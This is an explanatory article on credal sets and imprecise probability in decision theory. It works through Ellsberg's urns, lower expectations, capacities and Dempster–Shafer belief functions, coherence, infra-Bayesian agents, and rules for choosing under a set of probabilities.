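# Credal Sets and Imprecise Beliefs in Decision Theory: When an Agent's Beliefs Can Be Written as a Set of Probabilities or Environments

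## Beliefs without exact probabilities: the basic ideas

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent one agent's belief. Orthodox Bayesian theory represents a belief with a single distribution, so the agent has an exact degree of belief in every proposition it can consider. Theories of imprecise probability drop that requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) motivates them with the question of why someone's degree of belief that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75 and not 0.75001. Statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers use such theories, and since 2020 a few mathematicians have extended them to agents that act on their surroundings and learn from the results.

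### Ellsberg's two urns

The best-known case against exact probabilities comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. Urn I may hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100, and the bettor has no idea how many. The bettor has checked that urn II holds 50 of each colour. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from the urn has that colour, and nothing otherwise.

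Most of the people Ellsberg asked didn't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they preferred urn II both for a bet on red and for a bet on black.

No single probability fits these choices. Suppose the bettor gives red probability p in urn I. Preferring urn II for the bet on red means that p < 1/2. Black in urn I has probability 1 − p, so preferring urn II for the bet on black means that 1 − p < 1/2, or p > 1/2. The size of the prize and the bettor's attitude to money make no difference, because every bet has the same two outcomes. A minority preferred urn I for both colours, and the same argument with the inequalities reversed rules out a single probability for them too.

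Confusion may not explain all of these choices, since some people kept them even after Ellsberg gave them time to reconsider in light of the axioms they were violating. The statistician Leonard Savage had published these axioms in 1954, and they imply that a rational agent has exact probabilities. Some people, like Paul Samuelson, sided with the axioms, but Savage himself was still violating them when Ellsberg last tested him. Showing people a small, evenly split sample from urn I also didn't change the pattern much.

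Ellsberg acknowledged that he collected these answers under "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Many later experiments found the same preferences, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites some in which they were rarer than researchers had assumed. It also reports a rival explanation from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. In ordinary life a person who offers a bet usually has some advantage, so people may suspect that somebody could have rigged the unknown urn, and a model with exact probabilities can reproduce that suspicion. This seems a good reason not to treat the urns as proof that sensible people lack exact probabilities. But the explanation depends on a possible opponent, and for a bettor who is sure that nobody rigged anything, the two inequalities still have no solution.

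### Credal sets and lower expectations

A bettor in front of urn I has *Knightian uncertainty* about the colour, which means the bettor assigns no probabilities to it. This differs from holding a probability with little confidence, since a person who answers "about a half, but I wouldn't swear to it" has still given a number. It also differs from having an exact probability but being unable to find it by introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Katie Steele observed that a hidden probability would still show up in the bettor's choices, and no probability fits the pattern of choices Ellsberg described.

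One way to represent such a belief is with the set of all distributions consistent with the evidence. With two colours, a distribution is determined by one number, the probability of red. Suppose a trustworthy person reports that urn I holds at most 25 red balls. The probability of red could then be 0, 1/100, 2/100 and so on up to 1/4, depending on the urn's contents, and the credal set is the whole interval [0, 1/4]. In general, a credal set is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents a belief. Requiring the set to be closed and convex adds the values between the probabilities for the 26 possible urns.

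The agent can judge a bet by its *lower expectation*, the smallest expected value of the payoff over all members of the set. In symbols, for a credal set C and a payoff f, it is the minimum of E_P[f] over all P in C, where E_P[f] adds up the payoff in each outcome times the probability of that outcome under P. The *upper expectation* is the corresponding maximum. For bets of $100 on urn I, with the probability p of red anywhere in [0, 1/4]:

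| Bet | Expected payoff | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 100p | $0 (at p = 0) | $25 (at p = 1/4) |
| Black | 100(1 − p) | $75 (at p = 1/4) | $100 (at p = 0) |
| Both bets together | 100 | $100 | $100 |

The worst distribution for the bet on red is the best one for the bet on black, so an agent that goes by lower expectations evaluates the two bets with different distributions, not with one pessimistic distribution chosen in advance. Lower expectations also don't add up the way ordinary expectations do. The two bets have lower expectations of $0 and $75, which sum to $75, but together they pay $100 for certain. Under a single distribution, their expectations would sum to $100.

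In Ellsberg's original case, the agent is told nothing about the mix of colours in urn I, so the set of probabilities for drawing either colour is [0, 1]. A bet on either colour then has a lower expectation of $0 from urn I and $50 from urn II. An agent that follows the maximin rule chooses the option with the highest lower expectation, so it picks urn II both times. Ellsberg noted that an older rule, which compares only the worst payoffs, can't explain this pattern, because every bet may pay nothing. The maximin rule doesn't explain why a minority preferred urn I. That would require a rule that gives weight to the upper expectation.

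### Why the sets are closed and convex

A closed set contains all its limit points. The open interval (0, 1/4) isn't closed, because its members get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it. If the probability of red could be any number in that interval, the expected payoff of a bet on red could get arbitrarily close to $0, but no distribution would make it exactly $0. Adding the endpoints gives the expected payoff a minimum of $0, attained when the probability of red is 0.

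A convex set contains every mixture of its members. Suppose the bettor learns that urn I holds either at most 25 red balls or at least 75. The remaining probabilities of red form the union of [0, 1/4] and [3/4, 1]. This union is closed, but it isn't a credal set because it isn't convex: mixing 1/4 and 3/4 in equal parts gives 1/2, which lies in neither interval.

There are two reasons to add the mixtures. First, a bettor with no view on which member is right can't rule out that somebody tossed a coin to choose between an urn with 25 red balls and an urn with 75. For a bettor who hasn't seen the coin, that process gives red a probability of exactly 1/2. Second, adding the probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4 doesn't change the lower expectation of any bet on one draw, because the expected payoff under a mixture is an average of the expected payoffs under its components and so can't fall below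 the smaller of them. Bets on red and on black each have a lower expectation of $0, with or without the mixtures.

Filling the gap between the two intervals can change a bet's value when the payoff depends on more than one draw. Suppose a bet pays $100 if two draws, with the first ball put back, show the same colour. The probability of winning is p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 5/8 for every p in the two intervals but only 1/2 at p = 1/2. A maximin bettor who fills the gap before considering the second draw would therefore value the bet at $50 instead of $62.50. The bettor can avoid this by mixing distributions over *pairs* of draws. An even mixture of "p = 1/4 both times" and "p = 3/4 both times" still gives matching colours a probability of 5/8. Making the set convex doesn't change how the maximin agent values a bet as long as the distributions cover everything on which the payoff depends.

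Definitions of "credal set" vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the term to any set of probability functions that represents a belief. Gert de Cooman, in lecture slides for a summer school on imprecise probability, requires the set to be closed and convex, but notes that both conditions can be relaxed later.

### Actions, observations, policies and environments

Often the payoff depends on a sequence of events, some of which the agent's choices cause. For example, the agent might draw twice, choosing an urn each time and returning each ball to its urn, and receive $100 for each red ball. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn by acting, the choices of urn are the agent's *actions* and the colours are its *observations*. A *history* is a sequence of alternating actions and observations, such as "urn II, black, urn I, red".

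A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action after every history. One policy here is to start with urn II, stay with it after a red ball, and switch to urn I after a black one. There are eight policies if we ignore what a policy does after histories it can't lead to, because the agent chooses between two urns at the start, after a red first ball, and after a black first ball.

An *environment* is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation from the history and the latest action. Suppose urn I in fact holds 25 red balls. Then the environment gives red a probability of 1/2 whenever the agent picks urn II and 1/4 whenever it picks urn I. (If the balls stayed out of the urns, the history would matter too: after one red ball from urn II, the chance of a second would be 49/99.) Together, the policy and the environment fix a probability for each complete history:

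| History | Probability | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urn II, red, urn II, red | 1/4 | $200 |
| Urn II, red, urn II, black | 1/4 | $100 |
| Urn II, black, urn I, red | 1/8 | $100 |
| Urn II, black, urn I, black | 3/8 | $0 |

The expected reward is $87.50. If the agent knows only that urn I holds at most 25 red balls, there is one possible environment for each p in [0, 1/4]. This policy's expected reward is then 75 + 50p dollars, and its lower expectation is $75.

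The environment's responses depend on what the agent has done, not on its policy. Two agents that have both just drawn a black ball from urn II and now reach into urn I face the same odds, even if only one of them would have switched urns after a red ball.

Policies here are deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same action. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, explain this choice in their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An agent can still randomise by using a random number generator, but they count the generator as part of the environment, so it may be biased, insecure or missing. Allowing policies themselves to be random would mean assuming that the agent has a perfect source of randomness that nothing else in the world can read.

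### Realizability

A Bayesian agent that doesn't know its environment assigns a probability to each environment in a set of hypotheses and updates these probabilities as it makes observations. The problem is *realizable* if the true environment is among the hypotheses. Kosoy said in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that there are theorems showing the agent's predictions converge to what actually happens in this case. These theorems don't apply if the true environment is missing. Some substitutes exist, but they need strong assumptions, such as that the world settles into a stable statistical pattern.

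An agent smaller than its world can't count on realizability. It has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the whole agent. The world contains the agent, and perhaps more complicated agents, so an exact description of the world is too big to be one of the hypotheses. Kosoy also argued from self-reference that an agent with a perfect prediction of its own next action could look at it and do the opposite.

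A set of distributions can avoid this problem because it can specify one property of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to this pattern. Any mixture of these distributions also gives the pattern probability 1, so the set is convex. The odd-numbered bits may follow any rule, including one that no computer could carry out. A bet that pays $100 if the next even-numbered bit is 0 has a lower expectation of $100, while the same bet on an odd-numbered bit has a lower expectation of $0. The agent can therefore profit from the pattern in the even-numbered bits without assuming anything about the odd-numbered ones.

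Filan asked why an agent shouldn't average over the set, as a Bayesian would, and keep a single distribution. The problem is that this distribution gives definite odds on every odd-numbered bit. An agent with limited computing power can use only averages that it can compute, so it ends up certain that the whole sequence is computationally simple, which may be false.

This approach still requires a form of realizability, because the truth has to lie inside one of the agent's sets. A set loose enough to contain the real world might give guarantees too weak to be useful. Tightening it enough to make them useful might require nearly as much detail as a full description of the world. How much the method helps depends on whether the world has properties that are both simple to state and worth exploiting, and mathematics alone isn't enough to determine this.

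### Two meanings of "belief function"

The phrase "belief function" has two unrelated meanings in the literature. The older one is the *Dempster–Shafer belief function*, named after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. It assigns each event a number by adding up the evidence committed to that event. In the urn with at most 25 red balls, we can commit 3/4 of the evidence to black and leave the other 1/4 undivided on "red or black". The function then gives 0 to red, 3/4 to black and 1 to "red or black".

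Kosoy and Appel use "belief function" to mean a function that takes a policy and returns a set of distributions over histories. The name *belief function over policies* distinguishes it from a Dempster–Shafer belief function. For the same urn and the policy of leaving urn II only after a black ball, it returns the set of distributions that give the four histories in the table above the probabilities 1/4, 1/4, p/2 and (1 − p)/2, for p from 0 to 1/4. In the general theory, each distribution can also have a weight and a constant payoff.

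### A short history

George Boole voiced doubts about exact degrees of belief in 1854, and John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that many probabilities have no numerical value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* begins with these two writers. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight proposed using "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the kind that can't be measured.

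Oddly, Knight didn't think the distinction mattered to a single bet. He too compared a man who knows the mix of red and black balls in an urn with a man who doesn't, and concluded that the ignorant man "would have to act on the supposition that the chances are equal". Ellsberg found this passage long after he had begun asking people about his own urns, and their answers contradict Knight's conclusion. Ellsberg went on to describe such people as holding a set of "reasonable" distributions, which shrinks as they make more observations.

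The philosopher Isaac Levi, who used the term "credal set", argued from 1974 on that a belief can be indeterminate no matter how well the agent knows what it believes. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published axioms for preferences that lead to the maximin rule over a set of distributions. The use of "imprecise" to name the field goes back at least to Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*.

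Kosoy came to the subject from reinforcement learning. She told AXRP that she had read little about imprecise probability when she had the idea of using convex sets to handle non-realizable environments. She and Appel posted the first results in August 2020 under the name infra-Bayesianism. They soon moved from ordinary credal sets to more general objects, because they wanted an agent that updates on evidence to keep endorsing the plan it had made beforehand. Their notation has since changed, and they now send newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which covers only credal sets until its fifth part, where it introduces the more general objects and problems about predictors.

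## When degrees of belief come from a set of probabilities

In the urn examples, the agent used what it knew about the urn to work out the credal set, and then found the lower bounds. Sometimes an agent instead starts with only a number for each event, such as "at least 60% sure that the ball won't be blue", and wants to know whether these numbers are the lower bounds of some set of distributions. There may be no such set or many of them.

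An urn holds red, green and blue balls in unknown proportions, and somebody draws one ball. The agent assigns 0 to each single colour, the same number x to each pair of colours ("red or green", "red or blue", "green or blue") and 1 to all three together. These numbers are the lower bounds of a set of probabilities only for some values of x.

### Capacities and cores

The agent's numbers form a *capacity*, which is a function v from events to numbers that gives 0 to the impossible event, 1 to the certain event, and never less to an event than to any event it contains. For example, "red or green" can't get less than "red". If v is a probability distribution, the number for "red or green" must also be the sum of the numbers for red and green, since the two exclude each other. A capacity doesn't have to satisfy this, and here red and green get 0 each while "red or green" gets x.

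The *core* of v is the set of all distributions P with P(A) ≥ v(A) for every event A. Mixtures and limits of such distributions satisfy the same inequalities, so a nonempty core is a credal set. For the urn, giving "red or green" a probability of at least x is the same as giving blue at most 1 − x. The core therefore contains exactly the distributions in which no colour has a probability above 1 − x. When x = 1/2, the core represents the belief that no colour fills more than half of the urn.

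### Dempster–Shafer belief functions

A Dempster–Shafer belief function is a capacity that comes from a *mass assignment*. This gives each event a nonnegative number, its mass, with 0 for the impossible event and a total of 1. The mass m(B) is the weight of the evidence that supports B as a whole without favouring any part of it. The belief in an event A adds up the masses of all events contained in A:

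Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all B ⊆ A.

Jaffray and Wakker (1994), in *Decision Making with Belief Functions*, give the example of a shopkeeper who expects one more customer to buy a television. Of the shop's customers, 60% own a low-priced set, 30% a medium-priced one and 10% a high-priced one. Customers buy either in the same price range as before or in the next one up, and the shopkeeper knows nothing about how they choose between the two. This puts a mass of 0.6 on "low or medium", 0.3 on "medium or high" and 0.1 on "high". The belief in "medium or high" is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the belief in "medium" is 0, because no type of customer is certain to buy a medium-priced set. They interpret the belief in an event as the probability that the event can be proved, here from what the customer already owns.

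A Dempster–Shafer belief function always gives the exact lower bounds of its core. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) describes how to build every distribution in the core by dividing each event's mass among its states in any proportions. To make an event A as improbable as possible, we assign mass to states outside A wherever we can. Only the masses of events contained in A must stay in A, and they add up to Bel(A).

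The same idea gives the lower expectation of a payoff without searching the core. The lower expectation is the average of the worst payoff in each event, weighted by the event's mass. If the shop earns $10 on a low-priced set, $20 on a medium-priced one and $40 on a high-priced one, the lower expectation is 0.6 × $10 + 0.3 × $20 + 0.1 × $40 = $16.

Now we can work out the masses for the urn. Each single colour has mass 0, so each pair must have mass x, and the three colours together get what remains, 1 − 3x. This is nonnegative only if x ≤ 1/3. No other assignment would help, because a belief function determines its masses uniquely, through

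m(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) Bel(B), over all B ⊆ A,

where |A| is the number of states in A. For x = 1/2, the three colours together would need a mass of −1/2. So the belief that no colour fills more than half of the urn has a credal set but no mass assignment.

### 2-monotone capacities

A capacity is *2-monotone* if, for all events A and B,

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B).

For the urn, this inequality restricts x only when A and B are two different pairs of colours. Their union is all three colours and their intersection is a single colour, so the inequality becomes 1 + 0 ≥ 2x, and the urn capacity is 2-monotone exactly when x ≤ 1/2. Dempster–Shafer belief functions also satisfy similar inequalities for three or more events at once. For the three pairs, the inequality is 1 ≥ 3x, which gives the threshold of 1/3 again.

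Jaffray and Wakker credit Lloyd Shapley with the result that every 2-monotone capacity gives the exact lower bounds of its core. The result can be proved by listing the states in some order and giving each state a probability equal to the amount by which v rises when that state joins the ones before it. If the order is red, green, blue, then red gets 0, green gets x and blue gets 1 − x. For a 2-monotone capacity, the resulting distribution is in the core, and it matches v on every event made up of the first few states in the list. Any event's states can be listed first, so for each event some distribution in the core matches v. If x is above 1/2, the distribution in the example is outside the core because green gets more than the permitted 1 − x.

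### Avoiding sure loss and coherence

Peter Walley's theory has two weaker conditions, which he justified in terms of betting. He interpreted v(A) as the highest price the agent will pay for a bet that pays $1 if A happens. Strictly, the agent will pay any lower price, and might or might not pay exactly v(A). The agent *avoids sure loss* if no finite collection of bets bought at these prices is certain to lose money.

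With x = 0.7, the agent would buy a bet on each of the three pairs for a total of $2.10. Any colour belongs to exactly two pairs, so the bets pay $2, and the agent loses ten cents for certain. In general, it loses 3x − 2 dollars, which is positive when x > 2/3. The core also becomes empty once x exceeds 2/3, because the three probabilities must sum to 1 and none can exceed 1 − x, which requires 3(1 − x) ≥ 1.

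*Constructing Lower Probabilities* (2013) credits Walley with proving in 1981 that degrees of belief avoid sure loss if and only if their core is nonempty. If the core contains a distribution P, no bet costs more than its expected payoff under P, so no collection of bets can lose in every state. If the core is empty, linear programming duality yields a collection that does.

The stricter condition of *coherence* requires that the agent's prices for some bets never imply a price for another bet that is higher than its stated price. With x = 0.6, the agent would pay $1.20 in total for a bet on "red or green" and a bet on "red or blue". Together they pay $2 if the ball is red and $1 otherwise, which is the same as a certain $1 plus a $1 bet on red. The agent would in effect pay 20 cents for the bet on red, but its stated price is 0.

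The core leads to the same correction. No colour can have a probability above 0.4, so any two have at most 0.8 between them, and the third has at least 0.2. When x is between 1/2 and 2/3, the lower bound for a single colour is 2x − 1, so the stated bound of 0 is too low. The bounds for the pairs are exact throughout this range. For instance, "red or green" has probability x if blue has 1 − x and red and green have x/2 each.

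More generally, a capacity v is coherent if and only if, for every event A, v(A) is the minimum of P(A) over all probabilities P in the core of v (the *lower envelope theorem*). The thresholds for the urn are as follows.

| Value of x | Core | Strongest condition that v satisfies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1/3 | No colour above 1 − x | Dempster–Shafer belief function |
| Above 1/3, up to 1/2 | No colour above 1 − x | 2-monotone |
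| Above 1/2, up to 2/3 | No colour above 1 − x, so none below 2x − 1 | Avoids sure loss, but isn't coherent |
| Above 2/3 | Empty | Capacity only |

Coherence and 2-monotonicity have the same threshold here, but with four states a capacity can be coherent without being 2-monotone. Suppose somebody tosses two fair coins that a hidden mechanism may link. "The first coin lands heads" and "the second coin lands heads" each have a lower probability of 1/2. At least one head also has a lower probability of 1/2, because the coins might always match, and two heads have a lower probability of 0, because the coins might always differ. These numbers are coherent because they come from a set of probabilities. But 1/2 + 0 is less than 1/2 + 1/2, so the capacity isn't 2-monotone.

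Someone who distrusts arguments from betting can still use both conditions. Miranda notes in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* that Kurt Weichselberger's theory of interval probability has equivalent conditions but does not interpret the numbers as prices. Coherence is a weak requirement. An agent that assigns lower probability 0 to every event except the certain one is coherent, and Walley considered coherence necessary but not sufficient for rationality.

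### Sets with the same event bounds

A coherent capacity has at least one credal set behind it, and the core is the largest. It often isn't the only one. Write distributions for the urn in the order red, green, blue, and consider the triangle with corners

(0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3).

On this triangle, each colour has a probability of at least 0.2 and at most 0.5. Each pair of colours has a probability of at least 0.5, because the remaining colour has at most 0.5. The six orderings of the numbers 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 are the corners of a hexagon that contains the triangle and has the same bounds for every event.

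A bet that pays $0 on red, $1 on green and $2 on blue distinguishes the two sets. The expected payoffs at the triangle's corners are $1.30, $0.90 and $0.80, so its lower expectation is $0.80. The hexagon's lower expectation is $0.70, at the corner (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which lies outside the triangle. An agent that goes by lower expectations would buy the bet for $0.75 if its credal set were the triangle, but not if it were the hexagon.

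The payoff is the sum of a $1 bet on "green or blue" and a $1 bet on blue, which have lower expectations of $0.50 and $0.20. On the hexagon, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is the worst distribution for both bets, so the payoff's lower expectation is the sum of theirs, $0.70. No distribution in the triangle is worst for both bets, so there the payoff's lower expectation is higher than the sum of theirs, as it was for the bets on red and black in urn I.

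The problem arises even when the bounds are well behaved. Here their core is the hexagon, and the capacity is a Dempster–Shafer belief function, with masses of 0.2 on each colour, 0.1 on each pair and 0.1 on all three. The problem can't arise with two states, where a credal set is an interval for one probability. With three or more, the mixtures of finitely many distributions generally fill only part of the core of their lower bounds, as *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets* (2024) notes.

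Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026), in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, study how a set of probabilities gives bounds on the probability of an event in much more general spaces, and they allow the events themselves to be vague. They describe an event by the outcomes that definitely belong to it and the outcomes that definitely don't. In one example, a quantity is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and its critical range definitely includes the values from 0.8 to 0.85 and definitely excludes those below 0.7 or above 0.95. The probability that the quantity falls in this range is then between 0.05 and 0.25, even though there is only one distribution.

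When there is a credal set as well, the lower end of the interval is the smallest probability of the "definitely in" region, and the upper end is 1 minus the smallest probability of the "definitely out" region. Edalat and colleagues prove that the map from the set and the event to this interval is continuous in a sense suited to computation, meaning that the intervals converge to the right one as successive approximations narrow the set or sharpen the event. The map is useful for calculating bounds, but the set can't be recovered from the intervals because they depend only on the smallest probabilities of events. The triangle and the hexagon, for example, have the same intervals.

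### Lower expectations on all payoffs

A credal set's lower expectations on *all* payoffs do determine it. Suppose there are finitely many states, and L assigns a number to every payoff f. Then L gives the lower expectations of a credal set if and only if it has three properties:

- L(f) is at least the smallest payoff in f.
- L(λf) = λL(f) for every number λ > 0.
- L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

The credal set is then unique and consists of all distributions P with E_P[f] ≥ L(f) for every f. Miranda also states the result for infinitely many states, with bounded payoffs, finitely additive probabilities, and a suitable definition of "closed".

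Lower expectations have the three properties because an average is never below the smallest value, doubling a payoff doubles its expectation under every distribution, and a minimum of sums is at least the sum of the minima.

For the other direction, suppose L has the three properties. Then L(c) = c for any constant payoff c, and L(f − c) = L(f) − c. Let K be the set of payoffs with L(f) ≥ 0, or the deals the agent would take for free. Sums and positive multiples of payoffs in K are also in K, so K is a convex cone. It contains every payoff that is never negative, and it is closed because L is continuous.

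Fix a payoff f and a small ε > 0, and let g = f − L(f) − ε. Since L(g) = −ε, g lies outside K. K is a closed convex cone, so a hyperplane separates it from g. This means there are weights w, one for each state, such that the weighted sum of payoffs is nonnegative for everything in K and negative for g. None of the weights is negative, because for every state, K contains the payoff that gives $1 in that state and nothing elsewhere. The weights aren't all zero, so we can rescale them to sum to 1 and get a distribution P.

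This P respects L, because h − L(h) is in K for every payoff h, so E_P[h] ≥ L(h). It also satisfies E_P[f] < L(f) + ε. Such a distribution exists for every ε > 0, and the set of distributions that respect L is closed and bounded, so the set contains a distribution whose expected value for f is L(f). L(f) is therefore the minimum expected value of f over the set.

Another hyperplane shows that the credal set is unique. If two credal sets differ, one of them has a member Q that isn't in the other. A hyperplane between Q and the other set gives a payoff whose expectation is lower under Q than under every member of that set, so the two sets have different lower expectations for it. The payoff of $0, $1 and $2 separated (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) from the triangle in this way.

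An agent can use the theorem without pricing every payoff. In Miranda's example, Jack, a game-show contestant, draws a ball from an urn. He will pay up to €5,000 for a prize worth €10,000 if the ball is green, €5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. He will pay up to €4,000 for a second prize worth nothing if the ball is green, €5,000 if it is red and €9,000 if it is black. The theorem can help him work out what to pay for a third prize, worth €2,000 if the ball is green, €3,000 if it is red and €4,000 if it is black.

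Among the distributions that respect Jack's first two prices, the worst for the third prize is 20% green and 80% red, which gives an expected value of €2,800. His prices also commit him to buying the third prize for €2,800, because doing so is never worse than buying a fifth of the second prize at the price he set. Walley calls this smallest set of implied prices the *natural extension*. It also corrects original prices that avoid sure loss but aren't coherent. In the urn with x = 0.6, for example, it would raise the price of a bet on red from 0 to 20 cents.

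Two kinds of belief fall outside the theorem. One is a set of infra-Bayesian a-measures, which, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) notes, have an offset as well as a probabilistic part. The other is a belief that depends on distinctions lost when we close the set of probabilities. For example, an agent might be sure that red has a positive probability but unable to give a positive lower bound for it. The closed set includes a probability of 0 for red, so a free bet on red has the same lower expectation as no bet, although the agent has good reason to take it. Walley responded to such problems by working directly with the set of bets an agent finds desirable. *Probability Filters and Desirable Gambles* (2026) instead represents a belief by a collection of constraints on probabilities, an approach that also avoids some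 of Walley's criticisms of credal sets.

### Dempster's rule and the set of probabilities

Treating a Dempster–Shafer belief function as a set of probabilities may misrepresent it, even when the function gives the exact lower bounds of its core. Denœux stresses that Dempster–Shafer theory and the theory of sets of probabilities have different rules for conditioning, which means updating beliefs when an event is known to have happened.

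Dempster's *rule of combination* merges mass assignments from two independent sources. As *Reasoning with random sets* (Cuzzolin, 2024) describes it, the rule multiplies the masses of each pair of events, one from each source, and assigns the product to their overlap. It then discards any mass assigned to the impossible event and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Conditioning on an event means combining the belief function with a source that puts all its mass on that event.

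The urn with x = 1/3 shows how this can differ from conditioning the set. Suppose the agent receives a truthful message about the ball in one of three equally likely codes. The message would mean "not red" in the first code, "not green" in the second and "not blue" in the third, but the agent doesn't know which code the sender used. This puts a mass of 1/3 on each pair of colours. Then the agent learns that the ball isn't blue.

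When blue is ruled out, Dempster's rule moves the mass on "red or blue" to red and the mass on "green or blue" to green, and it leaves the mass on "red or green" where it is. Red then has a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Conditioning every distribution in the core instead gives red the interval [0, 1]. The core contains (0, 1/3, 2/3), which gives red a probability of 0 after conditioning, and (1/3, 0, 2/3), which gives red a probability of 1.

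The two methods differ on whether the colour of the ball can reveal the code. Dempster's rule keeps the three codes equally likely after the agent learns that the ball isn't blue. But the ball might be blue whenever the message permits it, in which case learning that it isn't blue reveals that the message was "not blue". The core includes this possibility and every other way the message and the colour might be linked.

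Walley took the mismatch as an objection to Dempster's rule. According to Miranda, he complained that the rule can produce conditional beliefs that aren't coherent with the original ones, as it does for the urn. Consider a bet that costs $3, pays $9 if the ball is red and is refunded if it is blue. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't blue, Dempster's rule gives red a lower probability of 1/3, so the bet is worth its price. Before learning this, the agent would refuse the same bet. It would gain $6 on red, lose $3 on green and break even on blue, so the average of the worst results under the three messages is −$2.

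Walley also gave a more general argument, which Giang and Shenoy (2010) recount in *A Decision Theory for Partially Consonant Belief Functions*. He asked which belief functions could represent statistical observations if Dempster's rule had to agree with Bayes's rule whenever the agent has a prior distribution. If the rule also has to combine independent observations correctly, only ordinary probability distributions remain.

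Defenders of Dempster–Shafer theory reject the betting interpretation behind some of these arguments. Giang and Shenoy deny that belief and plausibility (1 minus the belief in the opposite event) are betting rates when they come from statistical evidence. Cuzzolin cites a related proposal by Jacques Dubucs and Glenn Shafer, who interpret a degree of belief as a judgement rather than an offer to bet. The judgement is that nobody could exploit such offers to multiply their money by a large factor. They argue that only this interpretation suits belief functions, and that it justifies Dempster's rule.

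The objection seems right about learning, but it matters little for a single choice on fixed evidence. The core preserves every number in the belief function, and its lower expectations match the ones computed from the masses. It leaves out the assumption that new evidence is independent of whatever produced the old masses. If an agent has good reason to assume this, conditioning the whole set will lead it to conclusions that are too weak. Dempster's rule relies on the assumption, so an agent that uses the rule without such a reason will draw conclusions that are too strong. Choosing a credal set also doesn't settle how to learn. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) argues that no single operation should be called "the" update of an imprecise belief.

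## Choosing when probabilities form a set

An agent with a single probability distribution can rank its options by their expected payoffs. With a credal set, each option has a range of expected payoffs, and the ranges often overlap. Several rules exist for choosing in this situation, and they give different answers even for very simple choices.

Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls, and the agent knows only that between 30 and 70 of them are red. Let E be the event that a ball drawn at random is red. Its probability p can lie anywhere in [0.3, 0.7]. The agent must take one of three options: A pays $1 if E happens, B pays $1 if E doesn't happen, and C pays 45 cents for certain.

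### Six rules

An agent that follows the maximin rule compares lower expectations. These are 30 cents for A (at p = 0.3), 30 cents for B (at p = 0.7) and 45 cents for C, so the agent takes C.

The *Hurwicz rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives some weight to the upper expectation too. The score of an option is

α × (lower expectation) + (1 − α) × (upper expectation),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's pessimism. Setting α = 1 gives the maximin rule. A and B each score 0.7 − 0.4α dollars and C scores 0.45, so the agent takes C if α is above 5/8 and either A or B if α is below it.

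Under *minimax regret*, the agent picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret under a distribution is the gap between its expected payoff and the highest expected payoff available under that distribution. A's largest regret is 40 cents, at p = 0.3, where A has an expected payoff of 30 cents and B has 70. B's largest regret is also 40 cents, at p = 0.7. C's regret is never more than 25 cents, so the agent picks C.

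Regret depends on the other available options, so adding an option can change the agent's choice even if the agent doesn't take it. Suppose we add an option that pays $2 if E happens and loses $1 if it doesn't. At p = 0.7 its expected payoff is $1.10, which raises C's largest regret to 65 cents. A's largest regret stays at 40 cents, and B and the new option each have a largest regret of 80 cents, so the agent switches from C to A. Denœux gives a similar example with stocks and considers such reversals a convincing reason to reject the rule.

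The other three rules only eliminate options and may leave several. An option is *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected payoff under at least one distribution in the set. A qualifies when p is at least 1/2 and B when p is at most 1/2. C never qualifies, because the better of A and B always has an expected payoff of at least 50 cents. Isaac Levi required a rational choice to be E-admissible and let the agent's other values narrow the choice further.

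*Maximality*, which Walley favoured, eliminates an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set. A beats C only when p is above 0.45, and B beats C only when p is below 0.55. At least one of them beats C at every value of p, but neither does so at all values, so maximality keeps all three options.

*Interval dominance* eliminates an option only if its upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation. All three options also survive this test. It is weaker than maximality because it ignores that the same p determines both expected payoffs. For example, an option that pays 70 cents if E happens and 10 cents otherwise has an expected payoff between 28 and 52 cents. Maximality eliminates it because A has a higher expected payoff at every p, but interval dominance keeps it because 52 cents is above every other option's lower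 expectation.

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, proves how the rules are related after discarding any option that does no better than another in every state and worse in at least one. E-admissible options are always maximal, and maximal options always survive interval dominance. A maximin choice is also maximal, because an alternative that beat it under every distribution would have a higher lower expectation. But a maximin choice need not be E-admissible, and C is an example of one that isn't.

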